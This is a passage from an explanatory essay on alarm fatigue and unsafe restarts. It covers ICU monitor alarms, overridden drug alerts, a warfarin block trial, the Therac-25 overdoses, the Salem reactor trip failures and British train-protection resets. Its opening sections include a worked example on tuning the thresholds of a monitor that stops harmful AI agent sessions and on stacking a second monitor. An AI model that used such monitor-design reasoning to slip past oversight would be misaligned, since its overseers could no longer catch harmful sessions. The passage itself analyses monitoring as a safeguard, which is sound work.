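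A plant can look for these differences in its own records. If unchecked resets cluster on busy shifts, overload is the likely reason. If they follow trips from one sensor known to be unreliable, operators are probably giving its trips less weight. Habituation is more plausible if operators are just as careless with trips they know to be reliable.

### Whether fewer false alarms always help

The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the alarm's threshold, but the alarm then misses more real dangers. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the agent monitor's false-positive rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent but also cuts its sensitivity from 90 to 60 percent. The monitor now makes about 16 stops, six of them correct. Its positive predictive value rises from 8 to 38 percent, but it misses four harmful sessions instead of one.

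The stricter setting is better only if it improves the reviewers' judgement enough that they handle more real stops correctly than before. Even if they handled all six correctly, they would only match reviewers who handled six of the nine under the old setting. A designer would have to measure how reviewers behave at each setting to know which was safer.

People may also stop looking for the dangers that the alarm misses. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes *compliance*, acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, relaxing when it is silent. How much people should comply depends on the positive predictive value, and how much they should rely on silence depends on the *negative predictive value*, the share of silences during which there is no danger. For the agent monitor, this share is about 99.99 percent at the original setting and 99.96 percent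 at the stricter one, so reviewers would have little reason to inspect the sessions it leaves running.

Manzey and colleagues measured reliance by counting how often students checked containers that the system had passed. When 98 percent of those containers were free of faults, students checked practically none, so the few faults the system missed went through. When 93 percent were free of faults, students checked about 40 percent of the containers, but only about 9 percent when they also had the extra task. A busy crew may therefore assume there is no danger when no alarm sounds, even after the safeguard has missed some real dangers.

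*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) makes the best case for cutting false alarms anyway. In its experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge for failures. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, while a fourth group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

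Students whose alarm gave false alarms took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a real failure when the alarm sounded. That was slower than students with no alarm, who took 0.91 seconds, and students with a perfect alarm, who took 0.41 seconds. The false-alarm group still agreed with 93 percent of the true alarms, so the main harm was slower responses, probably because these students double-checked the gauge. Students whose alarm missed failures responded to its rare alerts as fast as those with the perfect alarm.

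The false alarms also made students less willing to rely on the alarm's silence, although it never missed a failure. Even while the alarm was silent, these students did worse at the joystick task, apparently because they kept watching the gauge. Manzey and colleagues found no such effect, but they had not designed their experiments to detect it. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage overall than misses. That holds for a task in which a missed failure hurt nobody, but it is a poor basis for setting the threshold on a furnace.

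A better detector can reduce false alarms without missing as many dangers. In the agent example, a second monitor with the original error rates could review the 109 stopped sessions and release those it classified as harmless. If its errors were independent of the first monitor's, it would confirm about eight of the nine real stops and only one of the 100 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 89 percent. Two monitors built on the same model would probably make many of the same errors, which would make the gain much smaller.

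## What clinicians do with alarms and blocked orders

Hospital staff work with unreliable alarms for years, while volunteers in a laboratory face them for only a session or two. Researchers have recorded how staff respond to bedside monitors and to warnings about drug orders. One randomised trial tested a block on drug orders, which comes closer to an industrial trip than a warning does.

### Alarms in intensive care

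A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. It gives an alarm if a reading crosses a limit or its software detects an abnormal rhythm. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

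Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 of the audible alarms, covering six abnormal heart rhythms, against the stored recordings and judged 88.8 percent to be false. A single patient accounted for 45 percent of these alarms, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 percent of the other patients' alarms were false too. A bigger limitation is that the researchers checked only about 3 percent of the audible alarms, and none for blood pressure or breathing.

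Real alarms seldom called for treatment either. The monitors gave 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can stop the heart from pumping properly. Only 502 were real, and 334 of those came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Of the other 168, 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines begin to recommend drug treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. A nurse who ignored every ventricular tachycardia alarm would have been right more than 99 percent of the time but would have missed six patients whose lives were in danger.

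Many of the alarms came from poorly chosen settings. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat had an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, or one every 17 seconds. The patient's heart rate hovered around the alarm limit of 130 beats a minute. The nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and switched the irregular-heartbeat alarm to a silent message, but did neither.

Alarms that warn of a stopped heart are latching, meaning they keep sounding until a clinician silences them. A patient can set one off by brushing their teeth.

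PSNet cites a *Boston Globe* investigation that linked more than 200 deaths over five years to staff failing to respond properly to monitor alarms. Drew and colleagues describe a death that made the news in 2010, in which several low-heart-rate alarms sounded before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. This suggests habituation more than a decision to ignore the alarms, although memories after a death are weak evidence.

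### Whether nurses slow down after many alarms

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 210 hours of 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. They called an alarm *actionable* if it correctly showed a problem that led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation at the bedside. In intensive care, 13 percent of alarms about a patient's condition were actionable, compared with 1 percent on an ordinary ward.

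The researchers counted how many non-actionable alarms each patient had in the previous two hours. They timed how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in after a potentially critical alarm when no clinician was already there. The table shows these response times in minutes for 647 alarms. The modelled times are estimates from a statistical model fitted to all the responses.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, median | Intensive care, modelled | Ward, median | Ward, three-quarters answered within | Ward, modelled |
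|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 |

From the top row to the bottom, the modelled response time tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. However, the ward's median response time was shortest after the most alarms. The slowdown there came from a minority of very late responses, as a quarter of alarms went unanswered for almost an hour. The bottom row covers only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, so a few patients could have strongly affected its figures.

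These results are consistent with alarm fatigue but have other possible explanations. A patient whose monitor sounds 80 times in two hours may also need more care, which leaves the nurse busier. The sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for this. They also counted earlier alarms from the same patient, so a nurse may have learned that the sensor was unreliable and sensibly given its alarms less weight.

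Nurses seemed more discerning in a larger study at the same hospital. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, researchers filmed 38 nurses and 100 patients for 551 hours. Nurses outside the room took about seven minutes on average to respond to an alarm, but less than one minute if the alarm was actionable. The hospital concludes that they were very good at predicting which alarms mattered.

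Nurses in that study also responded faster if they had only one patient or less than a year's experience, and they slowed a little with each hour of a shift. Less experienced nurses may have been quicker because they had heard fewer false alarms, or because they were less confident about which alarms could wait.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments and found that staff took only slightly longer to confirm alarms when there were more of them. Staff confirmed half of the high-severity alarms within 11 seconds and half of the low-severity ones within 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour added one second to the time for high-severity alarms, while about five extra an hour added a second for low-severity ones. Confirming an alarm may not involve examining the patient, so these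 times are not directly comparable with those from Philadelphia. Still, they give little reason to think that a heavy alarm load always causes long delays.

### Why doctors override drug alerts

When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and test results, and issues an alert if it finds a possible problem. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 percent of these alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an overall override rate of 79.8 percent for warnings about interactions between two drugs.

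A high override rate can result from irrelevant alerts as well as from carelessness. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined the medical records behind 382 alerts for 20 drugs and found only 7.3 percent of the alerts clinically relevant. A doctor who judged each of these alerts perfectly would therefore have overridden almost 93 percent of them. The researchers chose these drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the relevant share was probably higher for the hospital's other alerts.

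Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, found that prescribers overrode 78 percent of warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys or that need a lower dose when the kidneys work poorly. That rate is close to the average for drug interaction warnings, but reviewers considered only 29 percent of the 289 overrides they sampled appropriate. Two hospitals with the same override rate can therefore have very different safety problems.

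Reviewers usually judge an override by comparing the patient's records and the doctor's stated reason with treatment guidelines. In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, reviewers approved at least 83 percent of overrides of allergy warnings. Approval ranged from none to 84 percent for drug interaction warnings and from 12 to 88 percent for kidney warnings. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread for interactions, where reviewers judged between 3 and more than 90 percent of overrides inappropriate.

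Some of this variation probably comes from the reviewers and their samples. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) judged 68 percent of 496 overrides of interaction warnings appropriate, even though they sampled from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. In another study of outpatient prescribing over the same three years, by many of the same researchers, the figure was 12 percent. An appropriateness rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reviewers' criteria.

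Inappropriate overrides seem to be dangerous. Poly and colleagues describe an intensive care study that found actual or potential drug harm after 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Reviewers who could see the harm in a patient's records may have been more likely to call the override inappropriate, which would exaggerate the gap, but that is unlikely to explain all of a sixfold difference.

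The software sometimes shows an alert to the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, that warned when a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. Staff had designed it for infection-control specialists, but it later began to interrupt bedside nurses too. At the site with the most overrides, many nurses considered the matter outside their job. The researchers recommended showing the alert only to the specialists.

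### Defining alert fatigue

Many studies treat a large number of alerts, or a high override rate, as a sign of alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) searched 22 systematic reviews for a definition precise enough to tell whether fatigue was present. Only one review had such a definition, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Three of the 22 reported whether overrides were appropriate.

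*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that researchers have no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue and no good estimate of how strongly it depends on the number of monitor alarms.

To identify alert fatigue, Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a sustained, statistically significant fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. Researchers would also have to rule out other causes, such as a busier season. If the doctors on a ward acted on 80 percent of the alerts that deserved action in the first three months, but on only 50 percent a year later, with a similar workload and similar alerts, that would suggest fatigue. If they had acted on 50 percent from the start, poorly designed alerts or a mistaken view of the risk would be more likely explanations.

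The recommended measure distinguishes people whose responses to an alert have got worse from people who always ignored it, which an override rate cannot do. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the measure. It would also miss doctors who arrived already worn down by alerts at their last hospital, and it depends on judgements of appropriateness, which have varied widely between studies.

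Their review also suggests comparing override rates across types of alert. If doctors override every type about equally often, fatigue is a plausible cause. If they mostly override one type, they may be misjudging that danger, and explaining its severity more clearly could help more than showing fewer alerts.

### A trial of a nearly hard stop

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of a hard stop at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. The hard stop concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter. The alert was therefore much better justified than most.

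The trial began in August 2006, and the researchers planned to run it for seven months. They randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors in training, to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the bleeding risk, which was already the hospitals' practice. In the other group, the computer blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". A doctor ordering warfarin had to stop the antibiotic first, and a doctor whose patient urgently needed the antibiotic had to contact the pharmacy.

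The researchers called the block "nearly" hard because doctors had one way around it without a pharmacist. Doctors could record that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. They used this route for seven alerts during the trial.

The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the blocked drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57 percent of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5 percent of the 148 control-group orders that would have triggered an alert. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians, the block reduced the odds of a reorder by 88 percent.

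The effect is large, but the trial compared the block with a phone call, not an ordinary on-screen warning. Some pharmacists may have phoned after the ten minutes were up, which would make the calls look less effective than they were. Nearly 2,000 clinicians took part, but the result depends on the 55 who triggered alerts and the 45 in the control group who would have.

The block worked best in the first three months. The share of successful responses then fell steadily, but was still well above the control group's at the end. This resembles the decline that Ray and colleagues propose as a measure of alert fatigue. However, a reorder counted as a failure even if the patient needed both drugs, so some of the decline could be due to doctors learning how to get justified orders through.

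Each month, the researchers checked whether the block had delayed necessary treatment, and they found four cases in total. One patient received the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not get the antibiotic meant to protect them from infection. Two others received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board considered the cases serious enough to end the trial early. The board had at first doubted that the trial was ethical because it was so sure the block would work that it did not want to deny it to the control group.

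Four patients is a small number, but only 52 in that group had orders that triggered the block. Strom and Schinnar could not say whether preventing the drug combination did more good than the delays did harm, because that would have required reviewing how many patients who received both drugs went on to bleed.

A blocked order is the closest medical counterpart to an industrial trip, but waiting is more dangerous than it is with a furnace. A patient who needs an antibiotic gets sicker without it, so the order can safely stay blocked only for a limited time, as with the vent on an electrolyser.

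The ten-minute measure could not detect this problem, because a doctor who did not reorder may have found a better treatment, given up, or moved on to another patient. In the four delayed cases, the block stopped the order but made no one responsible for deciding what the patient should receive instead. A pharmacist who followed up every order still blocked after an hour or two might have caught the delays, but the trial did not test this.

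After the trial, Penn Medicine used a system in which ordering both drugs prompted a call from a pharmacist. About 300 patients a year still received the combination, sometimes for good reason.

### Reducing alarms and alerts

Hospitals can remove a large share of monitor alarms by changing the settings. *Alarm Management*, from the American health system Dartmouth-Hitchcock, reports that raising the upper pulse limit from 120 to 140 beats a minute cut high-pulse alarms by 93 percent. Adding a 15-second delay before the alarm sounds removed 80 percent of the rest. Together, the changes would leave between one and two of every hundred original high-pulse alarms.

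A short delay before an alarm sounds makes sense for readings that often correct themselves. In the San Francisco intensive care units, 80 percent of the alarms for a possible sign of poor blood flow to the heart ended within 30 seconds, and the sign has to last at least a minute to count towards a diagnosis. The same delay would be dangerous for a stopped heart. The number of alarms removed also does not show how many emergencies the new settings would catch late.

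Philips' *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026) summarises a 2020 study by Pater and colleagues in which a children's hospital cut alarm notifications from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day. Nurses were more satisfied and responded faster, while emergency team calls and transfers to intensive care did not change. This suggests that the reduction did not harm patients, but the study found no improvement in their safety either. Philips sells patient monitors, so it has an interest in the result.

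Hospitals can also make serious alarms easier to recognise. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center gave emergencies such as a cardiac arrest their own sounds, and nurses responded 15 to 59 percent faster. The hospital also reduced the number of alarms, so the new sounds may not account for all of the improvement.

The strongest evidence on drug alerts comes from a trial by Bakker and colleagues in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units switched in random order to software that showed only the interaction warnings considered high-risk in intensive care. *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, from the nursing leaders' association AONL, reports a 12 percent fall in high-risk drug combinations. Patients also spent less time in intensive care, and doctors monitored them better when such a combination was unavoidable, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored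 Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024).

Four of the nine units had not used interaction warnings before, so in those units the trial tested adding a few well-chosen warnings rather than removing bad ones. The overall result therefore supports selective warnings, but it cannot show how much of the benefit came from reducing alert fatigue.

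Across studies, alerts improve prescribing more reliably than they improve patients' health. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 found better prescribing. Only 11 measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage. Most of the research was of poor quality. Eight of the 13 randomised trials found better prescribing, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies, which suggests that the weaker designs made alerts look more effective than they are.

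That review also gives some support to patient-specific rules. Prescribing improved in nine of 11 studies of alerts based on a patient's laboratory results, compared with five of 10 studies of drug-interaction warnings. It also improved in all four studies of passive alerts, which appear on the screen but need no response. None of those four studies was randomised, but they support PSNet's advice to interrupt doctors only for severe risks.

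Requiring doctors to give a reason for an override looks less promising. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, staff overrode 95 percent of 4.4 million alerts and gave no reason for 38 percent. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that the most common reason at another Saudi hospital was "will monitor as recommended" (33 percent). Poly and colleagues point out that nothing confirmed whether doctors then did the monitoring. Doctors can easily end up picking a reason just to get past the alert, unless someone later checks that they did what they promised.

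Hospitals could probably make quick progress by starting with the alerts that staff override most. Excluding drug-interaction and allergy warnings, 11 of the Mayo Clinic's roughly 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of overrides in the first half of 2023. Staff took no action on 99 percent of the 303,166 reminders that a patient's medications needed verifying.

Such alerts can be hard to remove even when nearly everyone ignores them. About half of the Mayo Clinic's interruptions involved regulatory or compliance requirements. According to PSNet, software developers have also been reluctant to remove alerts because they feared liability if a patient was harmed without a warning.

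## Restarting without finding the cause

A doctor who overrides a drug alert can at least read what it is about, but people have also restarted stopped equipment without knowing why it had stopped, or without checking that the safeguard had worked. Investigators have documented such restarts in detail for a radiation machine, a nuclear reactor and a freight train.

### The Therac-25 and its proceed key

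The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Its Canadian manufacturer, AECL, installed 11 of the machines, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records.

The Therac-25's X-ray mode needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong as its electron mode did, because a filter absorbed most of the X-ray output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could severely burn the patient. The previous model had hardware interlocks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on software.

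The software could stop a treatment in two ways. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "treatment pause", meant for less serious faults, the operator could resume treatment with the same settings just by pressing the P key, for "proceed". The software allowed this up to five times before it suspended the treatment. Many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not mention these codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explanation.

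Pauses were routine. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the stops, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She had heard about "so many safety mechanisms" in training that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

On 26 July 1985, a woman came to a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, for her 24th treatment. The machine stopped after five seconds. The screen showed "H-tilt", a treatment pause and "no dose", so the operator pressed P to deliver the dose the patient had apparently missed. The machine stopped the same way again, and the operator kept pressing P until the machine suspended the treatment after the fifth pause. A hospital technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day.

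The woman had felt a burning sensation in her hip. An AECL technician later estimated that she had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with a typical single dose of about 200. She died of her cancer in November. Had she lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the overdose.

AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position, modified the design, and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Canada's radiation regulator also asked AECL to make any dose-rate malfunction suspend the treatment and disable the P key. AECL instead cut the number of retries from five to three.

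### Two accidents in Tyler, Texas

In a later accident, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986, the operator could continue treatment by pressing P once. The operator had typed "x" for X-rays, quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons, and turned on the beam. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54". A sheet attached to the machine listed this as a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later said meant a dose that was either too high or too low. The display showed that only 6 of 202 units had been delivered, so the operator pressed P. The machine stopped again with the same message.

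The patient had felt something like an electric shock at the first attempt and was getting up to find help when the operator pressed the key. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so she learned that something was wrong only when he pounded on the door. Later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second. The beam overwhelmed the instruments measuring it, which probably explains the low reading. He died five months later.

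The centre used the machine for the rest of the day and then took it out of service for tests. According to Leveson and Turner, two AECL engineers spent a day testing it but could not reproduce Malfunction 54, and one reportedly said an overdose was impossible. The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, said AECL told him it knew of no other overexposures. An independent firm ruled out an electric shock, the calibration was satisfactory, and the centre put the machine back into service on 7 April.

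Four days later, the same operator corrected the same typing mistake for another patient and got Malfunction 54 again. This time the intercom worked, so she heard the patient moaning and ran into the room. He died three weeks later.

The patient received the fatal dose before the machine stopped, so removing the P key would not have saved him. His death resulted from the centre's decision to resume treatments on 7 April. Engineers had tested the machine and ruled out one possible cause, so the decision was not careless in the ordinary sense. But nobody had explained Malfunction 54, and the centre had accepted a failure to reproduce the fault in place of an explanation.

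Hager took the machine out of service at once and worked through the operator's actions with her. The overdose depended on how fast she typed. If an operator edited the treatment mode quickly, one part of the program could keep the settings for X-rays while another moved the turntable to the electron position. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager told him to type faster.

The older Therac-20 had the same software fault, but its hardware interlocks prevented the beam from turning on. Ever since a training centre in Chicago had acquired one, its fuses and breakers had tripped as often as three times a week whenever new students used it. After hearing about Tyler, the physicist Frank Borger traced the trips to unusual ways of editing the settings. The trips had hurt nobody and had looked like a nuisance, but a dangerous fault was causing them.

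### What a second trip tells the operator

The Hamilton operator saw the machine stop five times in a row. How worrying a repeated stop should be depends on how often real faults cause repeated stops and how often spurious causes do.

In the earlier furnace example, one trip in six is caused by a real fault. Suppose operators reset the furnace after every trip without investigating. It trips again soon afterwards 90 percent of the time if the fault is real, and 5 percent of the time if the cause was spurious, such as a brief electrical disturbance.

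Out of 600 trips, 100 are caused by real faults and 500 are spurious. After the reset, 90 of the real faults and 25 of the spurious causes trip the system again. The probability that a second trip comes from a real fault is therefore 90 out of 115, or 78 percent, up from 17 percent for the first. A third trip would raise it to 98 percent if the same rates applied again.

These results depend heavily on the two repeat rates. The table gives the probability of a real fault after the reset under different assumptions, always starting from a probability of one in six.

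| A real fault trips again | A spurious cause trips again | Real fault, if there is a second trip | Real fault, if there is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 78% | 2% |
| 90% | 50% | 26% | 4% |
| 90% | 90% | 17% | 17% |
| 10% | 5% | 29% | 16% |

In the third row, a repeat trip adds no information, because a permanently broken sensor will trip the furnace as reliably as a real danger. Operators need another measurement to tell the two apart. The last row describes an intermittent fault, so a restart without another trip offers little reassurance. The Therac-25 had such a fault, which appeared only after a particular edit at a particular speed, so a day of successful tests at Tyler was weak evidence that the machine was safe.

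A clinic could have estimated these rates by recording its pauses. Without records, an operator who had often pressed P several times with no ill effect had little reason to be alarmed by a run of pauses.

Under the assumptions in the first row, a limit of three or five retries is hard to defend. The first repeat shutdown provides most of the information, and each further attempt exposes someone to a danger that is now probable. Even the first reset is a risky way to test for a fault, since 100 of the 600 first resets restarted the furnace with a real fault still present. The Canadian regulator's proposal to allow no quick retry after a dose-rate malfunction made sense for a machine that could deliver a fatal dose in under a second.

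### Salem, February 1983

Operators at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey knew why they had shut down the reactor, but they did not know that the automatic shutdown had failed.

A reactor of this type shuts down when control rods drop into the core. Two large electrical switches, called reactor trip breakers, carry the power that holds the rods up, and opening either one makes the rods drop. An automatic trip signal opens the breakers through a small device on each one called an undervoltage attachment. A manual trip also uses a second device, so it can work when the automatic trip fails.

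On 22 February 1983, Unit 1 was starting up, at about 20 percent power, when an electrical fault set off many alarms and disabled some equipment. Water levels in the steam generators fell quickly, and the shift supervisor ordered a manual trip. The operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back before shutting down the reactor. About three seconds before the manual trip, the protection system had sent its own trip signal, but neither breaker had opened.

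The failed automatic trip and the manual trip were so close together that the crew did not notice the failure. The plant's investigation focused on the reasons for the manual trip, according to the *Licensee Event Report* (1983) that it filed with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A computer had printed the sequence of events, including the failed automatic trip. But the plant had no formal procedure for reviewing a trip, according to NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983).

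Plant staff restarted the reactor on 23 February. Two days later, at 12 percent power, the water level in one steam generator fell too low. Both breakers again failed to open, and the operators tripped the reactor by hand about 25 seconds later. They spent that time checking other instruments because they neither understood nor trusted the panel showing that the system had sent a trip signal. It took them about 30 minutes to recognise that the automatic trip had failed.

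Their distrust had some basis. Later tests showed that a signal could light an alarm on one of the panels but be too brief to trip the reactor.

NRC inspectors arrived on 26 February and asked questions that led the plant to re-examine the earlier printout. It showed the failure on the 22nd, which no one had noticed until then. In a letter to Senator Joseph Biden, the NRC (1983) judged that the operators had responded satisfactorily both times but that the post-trip review was inadequate. It proposed an $850,000 penalty for the plant's violations.

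Neither event seriously threatened the public, because the reactor was at low power and the operators shut it down promptly. The margin would have been smaller at higher power. The NRC found that above 25 percent power, the pressure in the cooling system might have exceeded 3,200 pounds per square inch under some conditions.

Biden had asked how a failure with such a low calculated probability could happen twice in three days. NRC staff had been assuming about three failures to shut down per 100,000 demands, but that figure did not apply to breakers that had just stuck and that nobody had repaired. The second failure was much more likely than the first because the same worn parts were still in place.

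Breakers on Unit 2 had already failed twice, once in a test in August 1982 and again during a real trip in January 1983. Maintenance staff then cleaned and lubricated the attachments on Unit 1 as well. Unit 1's breakers worked correctly on 20 February but failed two days later.

The NRC therefore rejected a test procedure that would have accepted an attachment after a failure if enough successful operations followed. Its consultants considered even one failure a sign of severe problems, no matter how many successes followed. Their view is consistent with the last row of the table for an intermittent fault.

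### What the regulator required before a restart

On 8 July 1983, the NRC sent *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), known as Generic Letter 83-28, to every reactor operator and licence applicant. One of its measures was a *post-trip review*, meant to make sure that plants fully understood the cause of an unscheduled shutdown and the response of the safety equipment before they restarted. Operators had 120 days to report under oath how far they complied. They could decline a measure, but had to give a safety reason.

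NRC staff later turned the best features of the plants' replies into guidelines, which appear in NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1*. Before anyone authorises a restart, the review team should establish that:

- it has determined the root cause of the trip and the sequence of events;
- staff have taken action to correct the cause;
- the major safety systems responded within their specified limits;
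- the review has uncovered no further safety concern, such as a cause that occurs much more often than expected.

If any of these conditions is not met, a separate review committee has to assess the event. The team leader should be at least a shift supervisor and hold, or have held, a senior operator's licence for the plant. The second member should be the shift's technical adviser or an engineer trained to analyse how a reactor behaves during a disturbance. Unless both agree to the restart, it must wait until the committee has reviewed the trip.

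The check on the safety systems is the one that would most clearly have caught Salem's two stuck breakers. A team could explain the falling water levels and still miss the breakers. The condition about unexpectedly frequent causes covers repeat trips, each of which may look minor to the crew on duty.

Under the guidelines, plants should also preserve physical evidence. At Salem, staff lubricated all but one of the failed attachments shortly after the second event, and then could not make them fail again. The remaining one was later damaged. The repair may have been sound, but it made the cause harder to establish.

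Salem's new procedure had two levels of approval. Two licensed supervisors would review the alarms, recorder charts and computer printout, and interview the people involved. If the cause was clear and all equipment had worked as designed, the operations manager could authorise the restart. Otherwise, the plant had to investigate, a committee had to review the results, and the general manager had to decide whether the unit could restart safely.

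A restart was therefore harder to approve when the cause was unknown, but still possible. This is a sensible compromise because some causes are never found, although it requires less than the full understanding that the NRC asked for in its letter. It is still much stricter than the process industry's reset requirement, which a plant can meet without any diagnosis.

Salem had a review procedure, but NRC staff found that its supervisors did not understand the computer printouts well enough, even after training on the February events. The plant agreed that, until their understanding improved, an instrument specialist would review every printout before a restart.

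The regulator's approval of Salem's restart was not unanimous. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky did not share his colleagues' confidence that they had identified and resolved the underlying causes.

### Train drivers who reset and continued

Britain's Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) applies a train's brakes if the train passes a protected signal at red or approaches certain places too fast. The driver can reset the equipment from the cab, but after passing a red signal must speak to the signaller and get authority before moving. Railway staff call it a "reset and continue" when a driver resets the system and drives on without that authority.

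*Signal T172 passed at danger at Purley station, Surrey, 18 August 2006* (2007), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes one such event. A freight train had backed out of a yard into platform 4, and its driver had stopped where he could not see his own signal, which was red. He saw a green signal for the next platform and assumed it was his. At 11:03:09 his locomotive passed the red signal, and TPWS stopped the train 35 metres past it.

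The driver removed and reinserted a control key, which reset the system. He moved the train off again at 11:04:01, less than a minute after passing the signal, without having contacted the signaller.

The green signal was for a passenger train leaving on a conflicting route. Its driver saw the danger and braked from about 12 miles an hour, stopping while still in the platform. The freight train continued through points set for the passenger train, damaging them slightly without its driver noticing.

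The signaller saw on his panel that the freight train was still moving, but he had no direct radio link to its cab. He turned the next available signal red, and the train stopped there, 1,650 yards past the signal the driver should have obeyed. Nobody was hurt. The driver realised his mistake only when the signaller told him by telephone.

RAIB found that the driver did not understand TPWS well and was probably confused because he had used its override button a few minutes earlier, while leaving the yard. He also believed his signal was green. To a driver who believes this, an emergency stop looks like an equipment fault, but the stop was the best evidence that he was wrong.

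The cab display gave him little information that would have revealed his mistake. On the standard panel, the same light flashed whether the train had passed a red signal, gone too fast, or triggered the older Automatic Warning System. Rail Engineer, a trade magazine, notes that drivers had to work out which of these had happened and might conclude that the equipment was faulty.

How often drivers reset the system and continued is less clear. The Train Protection Strategy Group's *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015), a rail industry draft, refers to a series of these events in the system's early years, which prompted a review in 2004. Trains passed red signals 291 times in 2014, but drivers must have reset and continued after far fewer of these, since more than half of signals had no TPWS.

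The group's risk estimate included a 2 percent chance that TPWS would fail to protect a train when needed. The group assumed that the industry had already resolved the reset-and-continue problem, and the figure combines equipment failures with several kinds of driver error, so it cannot be used as a measured rate of unauthorised restarts.

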